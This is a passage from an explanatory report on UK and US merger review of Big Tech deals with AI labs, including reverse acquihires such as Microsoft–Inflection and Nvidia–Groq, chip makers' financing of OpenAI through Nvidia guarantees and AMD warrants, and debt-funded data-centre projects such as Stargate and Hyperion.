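Google had similar rights to consult and advise under a private side letter. The first version dated from October 2022, but the CMA learned of its terms only in April 2024, while reviewing Amazon. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA concluded that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic, mainly because Anthropic could buy computing and sell its models elsewhere. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic's UK turnover was again too low. Anthropic welcomed the decision and said it was independent.

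These results would be harder to reach today. Since January 2025 the turnover threshold has been £100 million. Anthropic had sales of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have passed the threshold in that quarter alone if 0.8% of those sales came from UK customers. Another test introduced at the same time can apply even when the target has almost no sales. It requires one party to have at least 33% of some UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other to have a connection to the UK. The CMA has estimated Amazon's share of UK cloud services at between 30% and 40%, so Amazon could well meet it.

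The partnerships would no longer be too small for the CMA to review, but the CMA would still have to find that an investor had gained material influence. Since 2024, Anthropic's larger minimum payments and its sales through cloud marketplaces have strengthened the case that it is dependent, although it also has more suppliers now. If Google gained material influence for the first time by buying more shares in November 2026, the four-month limit would run until about March 2027.

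### OpenAI was too late

Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that since 2019 it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy. That influence should have allowed a review, but the CMA had not thought one worthwhile in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the AI industry was much younger. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its new $10 billion investment. The CMA decided that Microsoft's influence had probably existed since 2019 and had not changed. By the time ChatGPT made OpenAI important, the period for reviewing the original deal had long expired.

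After OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, the CMA considered whether Microsoft had gone from influencing the company to controlling it by helping Sam Altman return. It invited comments three weeks after Altman's dismissal. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events. Microsoft had little direct contact with OpenAI's directors after the dismissal. It heard about the proposed new board through Altman, and its view was not decisive. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it found that OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part.

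The decision contains stronger evidence of Microsoft's everyday influence over OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI raised with Microsoft a possible partnership with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The partnership did not go ahead, and the other company built its product on OpenAI's API without OpenAI's collaboration. Microsoft's control of computing also limited OpenAI's ability to work with companies that used other clouds. As evidence of OpenAI's independence, it made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers.

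Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. It never used that right, and the 2023 agreement dropped it.

OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, whose details the CMA redacted. OpenAI was then preparing to renegotiate with Microsoft over its restructuring, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize Microsoft's power. The CMA also relied on internal documents from both companies, which showed that Microsoft had considerable influence.

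The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. It relied particularly on a January 2025 change that let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Officials had considered the case for 15 months when they formally opened the merger inquiry on 4 March 2025, and they closed it the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Because of the delay, the CMA judged a looser partnership than the one that had worried it.

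The campaign group Foxglove criticised the decision, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. In January 2025 the government had installed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as the CMA's interim chair, and critics suspected that political pressure had made the regulator more lenient. The published reasoning gives an ordinary legal explanation, describing several occasions on which OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests. Outsiders cannot fully test this explanation, though, because the CMA removed many of the examples that supported the opposite conclusion.

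OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft since the CMA's 2025 decision, so a finding of control would be less likely now. The CMA also said that its lack of power to review the partnership did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

Since 2024, large technology companies have also made deals in which they pay to license an AI start-up's technology and hire its leaders and many of its engineers. The start-up distributes much of the money to its shareholders and continues with its remaining staff. Lawyers sometimes call this a "reverse acquihire", from *acquihire*, the purchase of a company for its staff.

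Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection, a two-year-old company whose main product was the chatbot Pi, set the pattern. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the separate agreements. Microsoft hired almost all of the team and put Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. It also enlarged an existing loan facility and agreed to let former Inflection engineers help their old company for a time. The CMA redacted the sums, which press reports put at about $650 million in total.

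The four best-known deals differ in size and in what the buyer obtained. Most of the prices come from press reports.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and almost all the team | A company with a new chief executive that sells AI to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
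| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the company | The chief executive and a small group of staff | A data supplier that lost business from Meta's competitors |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder, the president and most engineers | A cloud service run by the former finance chief |

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer had left Google in 2021 and returned there as one of three leaders of the Gemini models. Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, a start-up building AI agents, and put Adept's chief executive in charge of one of Amazon's AI units.

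Meta's deal with Scale AI differed from the others because Meta bought shares. Scale prepares and labels the data that AI companies use for training, and its customers included Google and OpenAI. Meta took a 49% non-voting stake, which valued Scale at about $29 billion, and hired some of its staff, including its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer. Meta's competitors had reason to fear that a company half owned by Meta would learn what they were training their models to do. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale, and within weeks Scale laid off about 200 of its remaining employees, or 14% of its staff.

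Groq designs chips that run AI models quickly, and Nvidia is by far the largest supplier in that market. Nvidia described the deal as a non-exclusive licence. The reported price was nearly three times the $6.9 billion valuation investors had given Groq three months earlier. Nvidia probably would not have paid so much for a licence that Groq could also sell to others unless it also wanted Groq's engineers or feared that a competitor would get them.

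### Who gets the money

Many start-up employees earn their shares gradually, usually over four years. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer often replaces unearned shares with shares of its own, which staff can go on earning. A licence fee goes to the start-up, which typically passes it on to people who already own shares.

Suppose a start-up has 100 million shares. Investors own 40 million, and the founders own 30 million outright. Staff have earned 10 million and are due to earn another 20 million. A large company is willing to pay $800 million. In a takeover, it would divide the money among all 100 million shares at $8 each. If it pays a licence fee instead and the start-up distributes all of it, the money goes only to the 80 million shares people already own, at $10 each.

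| Who is paid | Takeover | Licence and hire |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $320 million | $400 million |
| Founders | $240 million | $300 million |
| Staff, for shares already earned | $80 million | $100 million |
| Staff, for shares not yet earned | $160 million, paid over time | $0 |

The licence deal moves $160 million from staff who have not finished earning their shares to everyone who already holds shares. The large company can compensate the people it hires with new shares of its own. Staff it does not hire keep a claim on a start-up that has lost its leaders and paid out its cash. The founders, who negotiate the deal, gain $60 million and usually receive generous new contracts.

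The parties can choose fairer terms. Groq's deal reportedly paid staff for their vested shares at the full $20 billion valuation and gave those joining Nvidia new stock to replace their unvested shares. Inflection's investors reportedly recovered slightly more than they had invested, a good result for a company whose product had attracted few users.

### Why merger rules may not apply

A deal can be worth billions of dollars and still not require notice to the US government. In 2026, companies must notify the government of purchases of voting shares or assets worth more than $133.9 million. This rule does not cover hiring staff or buying non-voting shares, such as those Meta bought in Scale. The authorities generally treat a licence as an asset purchase only if it is exclusive.

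The FTC and the Justice Department can still challenge a deal that needed no notice by arguing that a licence and a mass hiring together amount to an acquisition. But they would probably do so after the team had moved, and a court cannot order engineers to return to a former employer the way it can order a company to sell back a factory.

UK law is more flexible. In the Inflection case, the CMA held that a team and its know-how can count as a business if they allow an activity to continue under the new owner. It observed that AI products soon become obsolete without the people who develop them. It found that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to build models and chatbots, even though Inflection still existed.

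The CMA also had to find that Microsoft and Inflection together supplied at least 25% of some good or service in the UK. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added less than five percentage points. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft's share might well have been too small, so its influence over OpenAI, which the CMA could no longer review in its own right, helped bring the Inflection deal within the CMA's jurisdiction.

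The CMA cleared the deal because Pi was a weak competitor. It had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to keep new users. Competitors could easily copy its emotional style, and Inflection's service for businesses had barely begun. The CMA also established that a mass hiring can be a merger, but this finding made no difference to the companies because the deal was cleared.

The European Union had less power to intervene. Seven member states asked the European Commission to review the Inflection deal, which was too small for the Commission to review on its own initiative. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that the Commission cannot accept such requests from countries that lack the power to review the deal themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests and the Commission dropped the matter, although it considered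 the deal a merger. It had also decided not to review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, because it did not find that Microsoft had acquired lasting control.

### Escape from review or money for competitors

Critics argue that large companies choose these structures to take over potential competitors before an authority can object. Three US senators asked for an investigation after Amazon's deal with Adept, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. The gap in the rules predates these deals. A 2021 FTC study found that five large technology companies had completed 616 deals over about a decade without having to notify the government. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not require notice for other reasons. More than three quarters of the 616 included clauses that stopped founders and key staff from competing with the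 buyer.

The companies reply that their investments increase competition. When the CMA closed its Amazon case, Amazon said its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI" (The Independent, *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). Later events support this claim. Anthropic's UK turnover was less than £70 million in 2024, and it is now one of the strongest competitors to Google and Microsoft in AI models. Blocking the early investments might have prevented this.

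That defence is much weaker for deals in which the start-up stops competing. Inflection no longer develops a leading consumer chatbot, and its founders now build one for Microsoft. Defenders can fairly answer that Inflection was struggling anyway, that engineers should be free to change jobs, and that investors will back more start-ups if they can recover their money when one falls behind. Microsoft also told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot or for Pi's users, so an outright purchase would have brought it little.

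The Groq deal is the hardest to defend on these grounds. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Groq, unlike Inflection, was not obviously failing. It had raised $750 million at a rising valuation only three months before. The non-exclusive licence leaves Groq free to develop its chips further, but Nvidia hired its leaders, so it would have to do so without the people who designed them. The deal would therefore be a better test of whether these arrangements reduce competition than Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

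### Developments in 2026

The Justice Department reportedly started to examine Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. In January 2026 Ferguson told Bloomberg that the FTC had begun to look at whether companies were using such hiring deals to avoid merger review. A year earlier he had warned against speculation about AI partnerships, although this inquiry is consistent with his view that the largest companies must not neutralise new competitors. In February, Bloomberg reported that the FTC was questioning the company's competitors in a wider investigation of Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses. That investigation concerns whether Microsoft abuses its market power, so it can cover conduct that merger law does not, such as the terms on which Microsoft sells its software to customers of other clouds.

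The European Commission spent much of the year revising its guidelines for judging mergers. New guidelines can change how it assesses a deal, but not which deals it may review. Some member states can call in small deals and refer them to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a software start-up. The Commission approved that deal without conditions.

The UK is moving towards narrower powers. In January 2026 the government opened a consultation on making the material influence and share of supply tests more predictable. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb responded that the CMA had stretched both tests to reach deals with little connection to the UK, and that this had reduced business confidence. It urged the government to treat an investor as having material influence only if it holds at least 25% of shares or votes.

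Such a rule would give investors a clear line, but it would not cover dependence on a partner for computing and customers, which the CMA has treated as a source of influence. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI are now below 25%.

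## Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI: chip makers that finance their customers

Nvidia paid about $20 billion for Groq's licence and engineers, but it has committed far more to financing the companies that buy its chips. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip used to train and run most AI models. OpenAI needs more GPUs than its sales can pay for. Nvidia has helped by buying shares in OpenAI and guaranteeing part of its future rent, while Nvidia's smaller competitor AMD has promised AMD shares to OpenAI.

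### Nvidia's letter of intent

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would build data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The industry measures data centres by the power their machines draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as the systems came into use, or $10 billion for each gigawatt. The companies expected to switch on the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

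The letter did not oblige Nvidia to pay any of this. A letter of intent records what the parties hope to agree, and this one left the details for "the coming weeks". Ten weeks later Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the two companies had still not signed a contract, as Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, reported. By then the announcement had already helped to lift AI shares. In February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*

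Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that valuation, $30 billion buys about 3.5% of the company. Amazon and Nvidia, both suppliers to OpenAI, together promised $80 billion, about two thirds of the round.

Nvidia had probably not paid OpenAI the whole $30 billion by the summer. Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026) shows that it added a net $31.0 billion to its stakes in private companies over half a year. If $30 billion of that had gone to OpenAI, only $1 billion would have been left for all other private companies, and Nvidia was investing in Anthropic and many start-ups in the same period. Nvidia had also promised to buy a further $25 billion of shares, including $18 billion by January 2027.

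The third arrangement is a guarantee. In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of OpenAI's obligations at a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio. The guarantees Nvidia signed in August cover about 4.25 gigawatts there and have a limit of $105 billion. Nvidia therefore backed less capacity than the press had reported, but at the same rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt. It may choose to back another 3.8 gigawatts later, which would add about $94 billion at that rate.

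| Date | Arrangement | Binding on Nvidia? | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to $100 billion, paid as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts | No | None |
| 2026 | $30 billion of OpenAI shares | Yes | Up to $30 billion |
| August 2026 | Guarantee of up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power bills | Yes, as each lease starts | None unless OpenAI defaults |

Nvidia expects the first of the site's nine phases in the fiscal year that begins at the end of January 2028. Each lease lasts 20 years, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia stays liable only while OpenAI lacks one, which is also when Nvidia is most likely to have to pay.

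In return, the site must use only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. No published terms give Nvidia a vote over OpenAI's decisions, but Nvidia can decide on its own whether to support the site's expansion. Its terms also keep AMD's chips out of most of a campus where OpenAI will be the tenant.

### AMD's warrants

In AMD's deal with OpenAI, announced on 6 October 2025, the customer instead receives shares in the supplier. OpenAI plans to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, from which AMD expects "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" (AMD (2025)). A warrant allows OpenAI to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

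OpenAI's binding order is much smaller than the 6 gigawatts in the headline. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed with the SEC, shows that OpenAI committed to buy only the first gigawatt. It must clear several hurdles to earn and use the shares:

- OpenAI receives the first block after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and all 160 million only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. Purchases by approved third parties count.
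- AMD's share price must reach a series of targets, which rise to $600 for the last block.
- OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can turn any earned shares into stock.
- It must do all of this by 5 October 2030, when AMD cancels whatever remains.

OpenAI can pay the price of one cent per share by giving up some of the shares instead of cash. At $600 a share, it would give up about 2,700 of its 160 million shares.

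The contract describes the warrant as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement. The two companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes. It is an unusual discount because its size depends on AMD's share price and AMD's shareholders pay for it.

### What the warrant is worth and who pays

At $600 a share, the full warrant is worth

160 million × $600 = $96 billion.

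AMD's shares traded at about $165 when it announced the deal. In late November 2026, Scott (2026) valued OpenAI's warrant at about $72.6 billion, which implies a share price of about $454. That valuation is too high under the terms AMD published, because OpenAI cannot earn the last block of shares until the price reaches $600.

AMD blacked out the size of each block and the earlier price targets, so the last two columns of the table use an invented schedule. It assumes that OpenAI earns six equal blocks at share prices of $100, $200 and so on up to $600, and that it has already bought enough chips to earn each one.

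| AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares | Shares earned, invented schedule | Their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 | $26.4 billion | 26.7 million | $4.4 billion |
| $300 | $48.0 billion | 80 million | $24.0 billion |
| $454 | $72.6 billion | 106.7 million | $48.4 billion |
| $600 | $96.0 billion | 160 million | $96.0 billion |

The warrant's value falls faster than AMD's share price because OpenAI has fewer shares and each is worth less. But if the price reached $600 before dropping to $300, OpenAI could hold all 160 million shares, worth $48 billion, unless the undisclosed conditions prevented it.

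AMD pays no cash for any of this. Its other shareholders pay, because they own a smaller part of the same company. AMD has about 1.64 billion shares, according to Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. With OpenAI's 160 million added there would be 1.8 billion, and at $600 each the company would be worth $1,080 billion. Divided among the old shares alone, the same value would have been

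$1,080 billion ÷ 1.64 billion ≈ $659 a share.

Each existing share therefore gives up about $59, or 9% of its value. Someone who owns 100 shares has $60,000 instead of about $65,900.

AMD argues that shareholders bear the full cost only after their shares have more than tripled. But a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. AMD's had already risen about 175% by late November, when the company had only begun to ship chips under the deal. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst quoted in Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*, thinks incentives helped some of AMD's sales but pent-up demand for an alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If he is right, AMD's shareholders may be paying for orders that would have come anyway, though OpenAI's order may have persuaded other buyers that AMD was a serious alternative.

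In February 2026 AMD gave Meta a warrant for another 160 million shares, in a deal for up to 6 gigawatts that Reuters valued at up to $60 billion over five years. At AMD's November share price, the warrant would be worth more than the order. That comparison relies on a press estimate of the order's size, and AMD doesn't publish its chip prices. Reuters reported that Meta's warrant has no share-price targets, but Evertiq's *AMD and Meta sign multi-year deal for up to 6GW* (2026) listed them among the conditions. Together OpenAI and Meta could own about 16% of AMD.

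Other suppliers have since copied the idea. The chip start-up Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants tied to a $20 billion commitment, Marvell gave Google the right to a stake worth up to $12.2 billion, and Qualcomm gave Amazon warrants in a $60 billion deal.

OpenAI could sell its AMD shares to help pay for later chips, so the warrant is a form of finance as well as a discount. But each block of shares arrives only after the purchase that earns it, so OpenAI must still find the money for the first gigawatt elsewhere. One step is a six-year contract, announced in November 2026, to use 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity at TensorWave, a specialist cloud company (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) notes that TensorWave runs only 35 megawatts today and will deliver none of the new capacity before 2027. Neither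 company has disclosed whether the new capacity counts towards the 6 gigawatts.

If OpenAI ran out of money, AMD would lose sales but would not have to issue the remaining shares. Nvidia would lose sales too, along with the value of its stake, and would have to start paying under its guarantee. AMD's arrangement is safer for a supplier in a downturn but more expensive in a boom.

### How supplier finance can flatter demand

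When a chip maker invests in a customer that buys its chips, it records the sale as revenue and the investment as an asset, so the investment never appears as a cost of making the sale. If the customer fails, the chip maker writes down the shares, perhaps years after it reported the revenue.

Under US accounting rules, a supplier that pays more for a customer's shares than they are worth should deduct the excess from its revenue. The rule is hard to apply when the customer is a private company, because its shares have no market price other than the one its latest investors agreed to pay. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that the company mainly uses the money it raises to buy Nvidia's GPUs.

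Nvidia spent $58 billion on shares in the first nine months of its fiscal year, up from $5 billion a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026). It reported revenue of about $294 billion over the same nine months, up from about $148 billion. If every dollar Nvidia invested had come straight back as chip sales, those sales would make up a fifth of its revenue and a little over a third of its revenue growth. The real direct share must be lower, since some of the companies buy few chips and others have not yet spent the money. But an investment by Nvidia can also help a customer borrow from banks, and this calculation leaves out any chips bought with those loans.

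Nvidia sells every AI chip it can make, so another company would probably have bought the chips that OpenAI buys with Nvidia's money. If so, the investment changes who gets the chips but hardly raises total sales, which complicates the charge that Nvidia is buying its own sales. The investment would begin to inflate total sales if supply caught up with demand and Nvidia kept investing to keep sales up.

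Nvidia also has a strategic reason to support smaller buyers. Its largest customers are cloud companies that design their own chips. Someone who has worked on AI infrastructure told Fortune that Nvidia fears becoming a maker of ordinary, low-margin hardware.

Nvidia sells systems to AI cloud companies and agrees to rent capacity back from them. These commitments totalled $36 billion in July 2026 and shrink as other customers take the capacity. Nvidia reports the sale when it delivers the systems but keeps part of the risk that they will go unused. It has also signed $20 billion of data centre leases that it expects to pass on to others.

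The amount customers owe Nvidia also grew, from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in six months. FXStreet (2026) calculates that five customers owed about $44.1 billion of that in July, while the three largest had owed $21.5 billion in January. Nvidia gives some buyers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. Because it limits these terms to buyers with investment-grade credit, and its direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for others, the growth in unpaid bills is weak evidence about the finances of AI labs.

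### What the two companies' accounts leave out

Nvidia's net income of $118.0 billion for the half-year to July included $23.7 billion of pre-tax gains on shares. Like Amazon, it raises the value of its private stakes when a new funding round sets a higher price. It recorded $7.5 billion of gains on private companies in those six months and $150 million of losses. Nvidia also publishes an adjusted profit that excludes such gains, which was $54.0 billion for the July quarter, compared with $59.7 billion under standard accounting rules.

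AMD's adjusted profit errs in the opposite direction. US rules generally treat shares that a seller gives a customer as a cut in the price of the goods, and AMD began recording the cost when deliveries started. It took a charge of about $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share, in the third quarter of 2026. AMD revalues the warrants every quarter. Jean Hu, its finance chief, attributed the charge mainly to the higher share price and to changes in the odds that customers would meet the conditions. She expects the charge to grow, according to Ámbito's *El acuerdo de AMD con Meta y OpenAI*.

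AMD's adjusted earnings include the profit on the chips but not the charge for the shares it offered to help sell them. In 2025 Hu promised that the OpenAI deal would be "highly accretive" to adjusted earnings per share. The new shares will reduce that measure only when OpenAI and Meta meet the conditions attached to them. AMD expects to give more guidance on the timing in 2027.

Both companies disclose enough for an outsider to estimate the largest possible cost, but not the likely one. Nvidia published the limits and main conditions of its Ohio guarantees. Its note on private investments gives only a single total, and its note on unpaid bills gives the five largest customers' percentages without naming them. AMD published the warrant but blacked out the vesting schedule and exercise conditions, and it did not attach the supply agreement. A shareholder can work out that the warrant could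 cost $96 billion, but not how many shares OpenAI would earn if AMD's share price stayed the same.

### The telecom loans of 2000

Michael Burry, an investor who has bet against Nvidia's shares, responded to the guarantee by saying history was repeating itself. Critics most often compare the guarantee to the loans that telephone and internet equipment makers gave their customers in the late 1990s.

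Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by late 2000, roughly a quarter of a year's sales. Nortel had promised about $3 billion and Cisco more than $2 billion. Many borrowers were new carriers with few subscribers and heavy debts. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, which carried calls and data by radio. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. As the carriers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the orders the loans had paid for. Sales from the businesses it kept fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002.

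Nvidia's support for its customers is about as large relative to its sales as Lucent's was. By November 2026 its guarantees totalled $118 billion, or 28% of the roughly $424 billion of revenue it expects this fiscal year. Adding its private stakes, worth $65.5 billion, raises the share to 43%. In the risk section of its August filing, cited by FXStreet, Nvidia acknowledges that AI clouds and model makers want its chips but cannot yet get the long contracts or investment-grade finance to pay for them. Lucent's borrowers also needed a supplier's money because banks and bond investors would not lend them enough.

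Nvidia could absorb a loss more easily than Lucent could. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in six months, whereas Lucent's were using up cash by 2001. Much of the fibre that carriers laid in the 1990s sat unused for years, while AI companies today complain that they cannot get enough machines. Most of Nvidia's guarantees also cover buildings that have not been built yet, so it has several years to watch OpenAI's finances before the largest sums are at risk.

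Nvidia is worse placed than Lucent in other ways. Lucent spread its loans across many carriers, but OpenAI's Ohio leases make up 89% of Nvidia's guarantees. Lenders are repaid before shareholders when a company fails, and Nvidia's $30 billion investment is in shares. Unused fibre could still be used when demand arrived, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

### Could the losses spread?

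If OpenAI failed after moving into the whole Ohio site, Nvidia would in the worst case lose its $30 billion stake and owe $105 billion in guarantees, a total of $135 billion. That is about two quarters of net income at Nvidia's October 2026 rate of $65.3 billion a quarter. Spread over the years in which the rent fell due, the loss would be manageable for Nvidia as it stands today.

OpenAI would be most likely to fail if demand for AI collapsed, which would also reduce Nvidia's profits. Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies, mostly memory and manufacturing capacity, with $203 billion due in the fiscal year to January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. It can cancel or change some of these orders, which would pass the loss on to memory makers. OpenAI's AMD shares would also lose value just when it most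 needed to sell them, because AMD's share price depends partly on OpenAI's orders.

Start-ups depend on Nvidia's backing to reassure other investors as well as for its money. Nvidia took part in 105 funding rounds in 2026, often as the largest investor. Umesh Padval, a venture investor, said that everyone felt safe when Nvidia was among the shareholders and that traditional funds might hesitate without it.

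Nvidia replies that its customers now earn enough from AI to justify what they buy. Kress told analysts in August that "some will call this circular financing. We see it differently" (Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026)). She said that the supply of computing, not demand, limits the AI labs' growth, and that the investments are low-risk. Nvidia summed up the argument as "compute is revenue" and added that many labs now buy its systems, whereas a single lab drove demand a year earlier. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Estrada (2026), thinks companies are making money from AI "quicker than expected".

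The evidence for this is good for Anthropic, whose customers have covered nearly all its costs, but much weaker for OpenAI, which still needs new investors and lenders to pay many of its bills. Nvidia has given most of its credit support to OpenAI, the lab that most needs outside money.

Nvidia also sells to large cloud companies that have profits of their own, and they supplied $60.1 billion of its $115.8 billion of revenue in the October quarter. But Microsoft and Amazon are building much of their new capacity to serve the same labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. If either lab cut its spending, the cloud companies would have less reason to buy chips, even if their own finances were healthy.

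Current revenue also doesn't show whether OpenAI will be able to pay its rent in the 2030s and 2040s, which Nvidia has guaranteed. After the Ohio deal, Nvidia's other guarantees grew from $3.5 billion in August to about $13 billion in November, and it announced plans to back nearly two gigawatts of computing for another, unnamed lab. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang left in November 2026, has since told analysts that Nvidia will keep helping strong customers but will examine new investments and guarantees rigorously as the market matures.

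## Borrowing to build data centres

Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is meant to reassure lenders. A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and its builder usually borrows most of the money against a tenant's promise to pay rent. Lenders readily accept that promise from Meta but are warier of OpenAI, whose revenue does not yet cover its costs, so a financially stronger company usually has to provide a guarantee.

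### Stargate

OpenAI and its partners in the Stargate project planned to spend $500 billion over four years from January 2025, with the Japanese investment group SoftBank in charge of finances and OpenAI in charge of operations. The name Stargate now refers to separate contracts at separate sites.

Oracle, a business software company with a growing cloud arm, took the largest part. It agreed to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in addition to the first site in Abilene, Texas. The contract is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about $40 billion a year, and it owes Microsoft a fifth of that. OpenAI can therefore pay Oracle in full only if its sales grow very quickly or investors keep covering the difference.

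Oracle leases most of the buildings. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the campus for a company it owns with other investors, including funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private investment firm. That company borrowed from banks, mainly JPMorgan. Oracle fills the buildings with Nvidia chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. A different developer, Vantage, is building the next large campus, in Shackelford County, Texas. In 2025, banks arranged loans of about $38 billion for Vantage to build there and in Wisconsin. Oracle owes rent even if OpenAI stops paying.

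On 20 November 2026 Oracle said it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract. It had just raised about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Abilene was nearly complete, and Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia's newest chips at Shackelford within weeks. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) adds that Oracle had sold another $20 billion of shares a few months earlier, and that it also plans to rely on supplier credit, equipment provided by customers and advance payments.

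"Fully funded" means that Oracle can pay for the construction, not that OpenAI can pay Oracle. Oracle expects its operations to bring in more cash than it invests from the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in December 2027, and to have more than $30 billion to spare the following fiscal year. Both forecasts depend on OpenAI using the capacity and paying for it. Oracle also has less room for error than the other big cloud companies. In February 2026 its credit rating was two notches above speculative grade, or "junk".

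SoftBank is developing its own sites in Texas and Ohio, and it also borrows to buy OpenAI shares. In March 2026 it reportedly took out a $40 billion short-term loan, largely for that purpose. If OpenAI failed, SoftBank would lose a tenant and much of the value of its OpenAI shares, but would still have to repay the banks.

### Hyperion

Meta financed its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, so that others would owe most of the debt. Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of a joint venture to build and own the campus, and Meta would keep 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash at the start, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta, which had contributed land and unfinished buildings.

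Blue Owl's side borrowed through a special purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.581% interest and mature in 2049, the largest private debt offering ever, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared*. Blue Owl's 80% share of the building cost is about $21.6 billion. Much of the extra borrowing probably covers interest, which comes to about $1.8 billion a year, because Meta pays no rent until 2029.

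Meta will be the only tenant. It also manages the construction and the property, and has guaranteed much of the campus's value. Yet its balance sheet at the end of March 2026 showed the venture as an investment of $2.37 billion. According to its quarterly report for that date, Meta could lose up to $45.99 billion, including $12.31 billion of rent and a guarantee of about $28 billion.

Under US accounting rules, a company must put a vehicle like this on its own books if it controls the decisions that matter most to the vehicle's results and also has a significant stake in those results. Meta says these decisions are about finding new tenants and selling the buildings, and that it does not control them. On this view, what happens after Meta leaves matters more than anything that happens while it is there. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the argument but flagged the question in its report as "especially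 challenging".

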